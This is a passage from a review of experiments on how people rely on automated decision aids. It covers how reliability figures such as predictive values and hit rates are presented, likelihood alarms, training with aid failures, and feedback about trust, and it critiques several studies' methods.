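| Figure for alarms | 90% | 78% | 93% |
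| Alarms followed unchecked | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Figure for silence | 90% | 97% | 89% |
| Silences followed unchecked | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Total score per trial | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

Someone who hears an alarm cannot work out how likely a threat is from the aid's hit rate alone. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport aid that detects 95% of threats and passes 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, only 16% of alarms are true, but a screener who neglects the base rate may believe that 95% are.

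In the experiment, this mistake would make the weaker aid's alarms seem more trustworthy than they were (87% instead of 54%) and its silence less trustworthy (69% instead of 92%). Students behaved much as if they had made this mistake. Those told the hit and correct-rejection rates followed only 38% of the weaker aid's silences without checking, compared with 84% for those told the NPV. The overall reliability of 74% also made silence seem less trustworthy than it was, and students told that figure followed 47% of silences. But students cannot simply have taken the figures at face value, because the stronger aid's overall reliability and correct-rejection rate were almost equal, yet students followed its silence much more often when told the overall figure. Differences in how often students followed alarms were not statistically significant.

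Students who were told the hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest total scores, by roughly 0.7 to 1 point out of 15. Telling students the predictive values gave no clear advantage over telling them the overall reliability. All three groups detected threats about equally well, so nearly all of the difference in scores came from tracking. Du and colleagues attributed the difference to the time students spent checking photos.

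Schuler later reanalyzed the data and reported how often each group checked, so that explanation can be examined. With the weaker aid, students looked at the photos on about 62% of trials if they were told the hit and correct-rejection rates, 59% if they were told overall reliability and 44% if they were told the predictive values. When students changed from the weaker aid to the stronger one, they checked less and tracked better, by amounts that suggest each check lowered the tracking score by four or five points. An effect of that size can explain why students told the predictive values tracked better than those told the hit rates. But it explains only about 0.2 of the 0.7-point advantage that students told overall reliability had over those told the hit rates. Those two groups may also have differed in skill, although the researchers adjusted for tracking performance during practice.

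If a student lost that much by checking, the check was not worth making. If a student takes one second to report a threat without looking at the photos and three seconds after looking, checking an alarm from the weaker aid would gain about 1.8 detection points on average, and checking when that aid is silent would gain about 0.3. Students checked much more often than these gains justified. Some told the researchers that tracking was boring and that they preferred to look at the photos.

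Du and colleagues used a different standard, under which people should follow an aid's verdicts at a rate equal to their predictive value, so students should have obeyed 54% of the weaker aid's alarms without checking. This is probability matching. Schuler later calculated the optimum for the same task and found that people should respond to all alarms in the same way. The main result holds under either standard, because students who knew the NPV came closest to the best response to silence. However, every group received some reliability figure, so the experiment cannot show whether the predictive values helped or the hit rates did harm.

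Feedback after every trial did not correct students' response to a misleading figure. Among the 20 students told hit and correct-rejection rates, the number who checked nearly every time the weaker aid gave no alarm rose from 6 in the first 25 trials to 11 in the next 25. By the second half, 14 of the 20 students told predictive values nearly always accepted the absence of an alarm from that aid without checking.

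### Does a figure add anything to experience?

Schuler ran a longer experiment to test whether disclosing the aid's reliability is better than not disclosing it. The aid had a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%. The 78 students were in three groups of 26. One group received no figures, one received the predictive values as percentages, and one received them as frequencies. Each student completed 100 trials with feedback.

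| | No figures | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed unchecked, first 25 trials | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| Alarms followed unchecked, last 25 trials | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| Silences followed unchecked, first 25 trials | 28% | 29% | 48% |
| Silences followed unchecked, last 25 trials | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Total score, last 25 trials | 276 | 280 | 284 |

Neither total scores nor average rates of following the aid differed significantly between groups. Schuler concluded that students given figures adjusted somewhat faster, because their behavior had leveled off by the third quarter of the session while the uninformed group's was still changing. This is plausible, but the dissertation reports no test of whether the groups changed at different speeds. The uninformed group's data also came from an earlier experiment, so students were not randomly assigned to receive figures.

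The results of the two Michigan experiments are compatible. In the first, the weaker aid had a PPV of 54% and an NPV of 92%, so students who knew these values had good reason to treat alarms and silence differently. The values in the second, 67% and 75%, gave students much less reason to do so. Schuler chose them because they are close to 70%, where it is hard to decide whether to follow an aid or check it, and knowing the exact values doesn't make that decision much easier.

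People can also learn a good deal about an aid's reliability by using it. Schuler and Yang told their 41 participants nothing about how reliable the aid was. Over 100 trials, the share of alarms they followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%. Experience may outweigh a false statement. In a study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers that Schuler describes, people worked for two or four days with a 75% reliable aid in a simulated warehouse. Some had heard that the aid was more reliable than that and others that it was less reliable, but this did not affect their compliance or their reliance in the narrow sense.

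Participants in these experiments got quick and plentiful feedback, and the aids made many errors. A radiologist gets no such feedback after a normal mammogram and may not hear of a missed cancer for two years. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how much it could help to tell people an aid's true reliability when they have little chance to learn it from experience.

The third group received frequencies, a format that has worked well elsewhere. In the airport example, 100 of every 10,000 bags contain a threat, and the alarm sounds for 95 of these and for 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. It is then fairly easy to see that 95 of 590 alarms are true. Schuler reports that when Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems, the physicians worked out the right predictive value in 46% of cases with frequencies but only 10% with probabilities.

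Frequencies help by making Bayes' theorem easier to apply, but Schuler's students who were given figures received the predictive values themselves, as frequencies or percentages, and had nothing left to calculate. In the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students with frequencies followed nearly all silences without checking, compared with 5 of those with percentages and 4 of those with no figures. The frequencies changed how some students worked but did not clearly improve their scores.

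### Showing reliability with the verdict

If people are told the aid's reliability only once, at the start, they may forget it or it may be out of date by the time they need it. The Canadian combat identification project therefore tested displays that showed the aid's reliability during the task. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared a pie chart with a mesh that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. Each display was either part of the identification signal or separate from it.

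Bryant reports that people had a higher d′ with the fading graphic and depended on the aid more appropriately when the reliability display was part of the signal. Du and colleagues, in their summary of the published paper, credit both features with both benefits. The results are plausible either way, because a soldier can see at a glance that a signal is faint but has to look away from the target to read a separate chart. However, the study compared ways of showing reliability, so it doesn't show how much any of these displays would help someone who had no reliability information.

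Even a perfect display may add little if reliability does not vary much. Suppose "unknown" means "enemy" 67% of the time in half of all situations and 80% of the time in the rest. A person with a d′ of 1.5 who uses the best single criterion for both will be right about 82% of the time. Knowing the situation and using the ideal criterion for each would raise this by less than half a percentage point. If the two values were 25% and 99%, as they might be in a village and on a training range, the same knowledge would raise accuracy from about 78% to 91%. But an interrogator cannot measure how many civilians are nearby, so someone else would have to supply that information for the display.

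Likelihood alarms show how strong the aid's evidence is in the particular case. Zhou, whose study of subway baggage screening used four levels, set the 90% reliable aid so that 100 images would produce these results on average:

| Verdict | Images | With a forbidden item | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 27 | 24 | 89% |
| Warning | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 9 | 2 | 22% |
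| Safe | 57 | 1 | 2% |

With only two verdicts, the same aid would label 34 images "danger" and 66 "safe". Forbidden items would appear in 79% of the "danger" images and 5% of the "safe" ones. Grading the verdicts shows where errors are likely, though it does not make the aid more accurate. The two middle verdicts cover only 16 images but include 6 of the aid's 10 errors. A screener with limited time could search those images most carefully.

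This should help most when people have something else to do. In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this with students who responded to alerts while working on a second task. The students trusted a likelihood alarm more than a two-state alarm, complied with its alerts more and did better on both tasks. When they could check the raw data, they handled the alerts better with either system. But checking reduced their performance on the other task only with the two-state alarm, presumably because the likelihood alarm helped them choose what to check.

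An earlier experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz supports the same conclusion. People did better with a four-level alert than with a two-state one only when the tracking task they did at the same time was difficult. The experiment had about 8,000 trials but only six students, so it provides little evidence of how widely people differ. Fletcher and colleagues had people look for possible submarines in simulated sonar returns. A likelihood display changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but not how well they distinguished targets from noise.

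Zhou's participants had no second task. With the 90% reliable aid, their average d′ was lower with the four-verdict likelihood alarm (1.87) than with the two-state alarm (about 2.8; p = 0.003). The two formats did not differ significantly when the aid was 70% or 80% reliable. Zhou therefore recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable aids and two-state alarms for highly reliable ones.

That recommendation goes beyond the evidence, because only six people used each aid. Each person tried both formats, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different people, but two or three who misunderstood the middle verdicts could have produced the result. Zhou also recruited 21 students but analyzed 18, and explained only one of the three exclusions. With groups this small, the two unexplained exclusions could have changed the averages considerably.

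Zhou's explanation, that the extra levels lose their value when the aid is nearly always right, is also doubtful. By the paper's own figures, they point to errors more efficiently in that case. The middle verdicts of the 90% reliable aid cover 16% of the images and contain 60% of its errors, whereas those of the 70% reliable aid cover 64% of the images and contain 80% of its errors. People may still have found four verdicts confusing, as Zhou also suggests, but the problem would then be how they understood the alarm, not a lack of information in it.

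In a flight-simulator study published in 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave instructor pilots an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence in its diagnosis stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require different responses, so a pilot who saw the aid's confidence fall had a clear alternative to consider.

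### Training with failures and feedback about trust

People who start with a very reliable aid may go a long time without seeing it fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether seeing the aid fail during training would prevent complacency. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the rest were only told that it could be wrong. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to call up certain information, and the researchers then recorded how much of it they called up.

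Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, so experiencing an error seems to have had more effect than a warning. But participants in general still checked less than full verification required, and the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis later. Those who followed one had tended to check less.

The experiment was too small to settle whether such training prevents errors. With about 12 people in each group and one critical diagnosis each, even a difference of four errors to none would not be statistically significant. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. If the aid makes no mistakes for months after training, people may return to their old habits for the same reason they acquired them.

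Even a lasting increase in checking can fail to improve decisions. In later experiments with the same kind of task, Manzey and colleagues found that some participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis after calling up all the information that contradicted it. These people would need practice in working out what the readings imply before they look at the aid's answer, because training that only increases the number of checks would not help them.

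Trainers also have to choose how many failures to show. Du and colleagues gave students eight practice trials with the aid, which was wrong in four of them. They explained that these trials were only for illustration, but students may still have started the experiment with too low an opinion of the aid. An instructor who wants people to recognize rare failures has to show those failures more often than they occur, and should therefore state the true rate separately. The training also needs to include both kinds of error, because someone who has seen only false alarms has learned little about when the aid might miss something.

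A computer can instead tell people during the task when their trust seems inappropriate. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, participants managed uncrewed vehicles and agreed or disagreed with automated advice. In one group, participants whose trust was inappropriate got a message to take their time and check the display carefully. It did not improve their accuracy. All participants also used two versions of the display. They were more accurate, worked faster and reported a lower workload with the more transparent version, which gave them more insight into the automation.

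The messages were appeals to try harder and did not help people tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues distinguish between the loss from following an aid too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Such feedback might reduce the first loss but not the second, while the transparent display could reduce both. The experiment tested only one message, so feedback that identifies what a person has overlooked might do better.

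### When does the information change a decision?

Predictive values are the most useful figures for a person who has just received a verdict, but they also depend most on local conditions. If threats in the Michigan task became as rare as one trial in 100, the weaker aid's PPV would fall from 54% to under 3%, and its NPV would rise from 92% to 99.8%. Its hit and correct-rejection rates would stay the same if the threats were no harder to recognize. A developer can measure those rates once and print them in a manual, but a predictive value from one hospital or airport may be badly wrong in another. Users also need the local base rate, preferably with the predictive values already calculated from it. The figures must also describe the aid at the threshold people use, unlike the area under the curve that Bernstein and colleagues gave radiologists.

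Knowing the correct local figure may not change the best action. Suppose an airport screener considers a missed bomb 100 times as bad as an unnecessary search and has no other information. The screener should search after any alarm with a PPV above 1%, so learning that the PPV is 16% instead of 95% should not change the response. The difference would matter to a manager deciding how many searchers to hire. It would also matter to a screener who can look at the image again, because a second look is more useful when more of the alarms are false.

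Organizations can usually measure a local PPV fairly quickly, because someone investigates the alarms. Measuring the NPV takes longer, because nobody routinely investigates cases that both the aid and the person consider normal. The Swedish screening trial needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. By then a developer may have updated the software, so the NPV would apply to a version radiologists no longer use.
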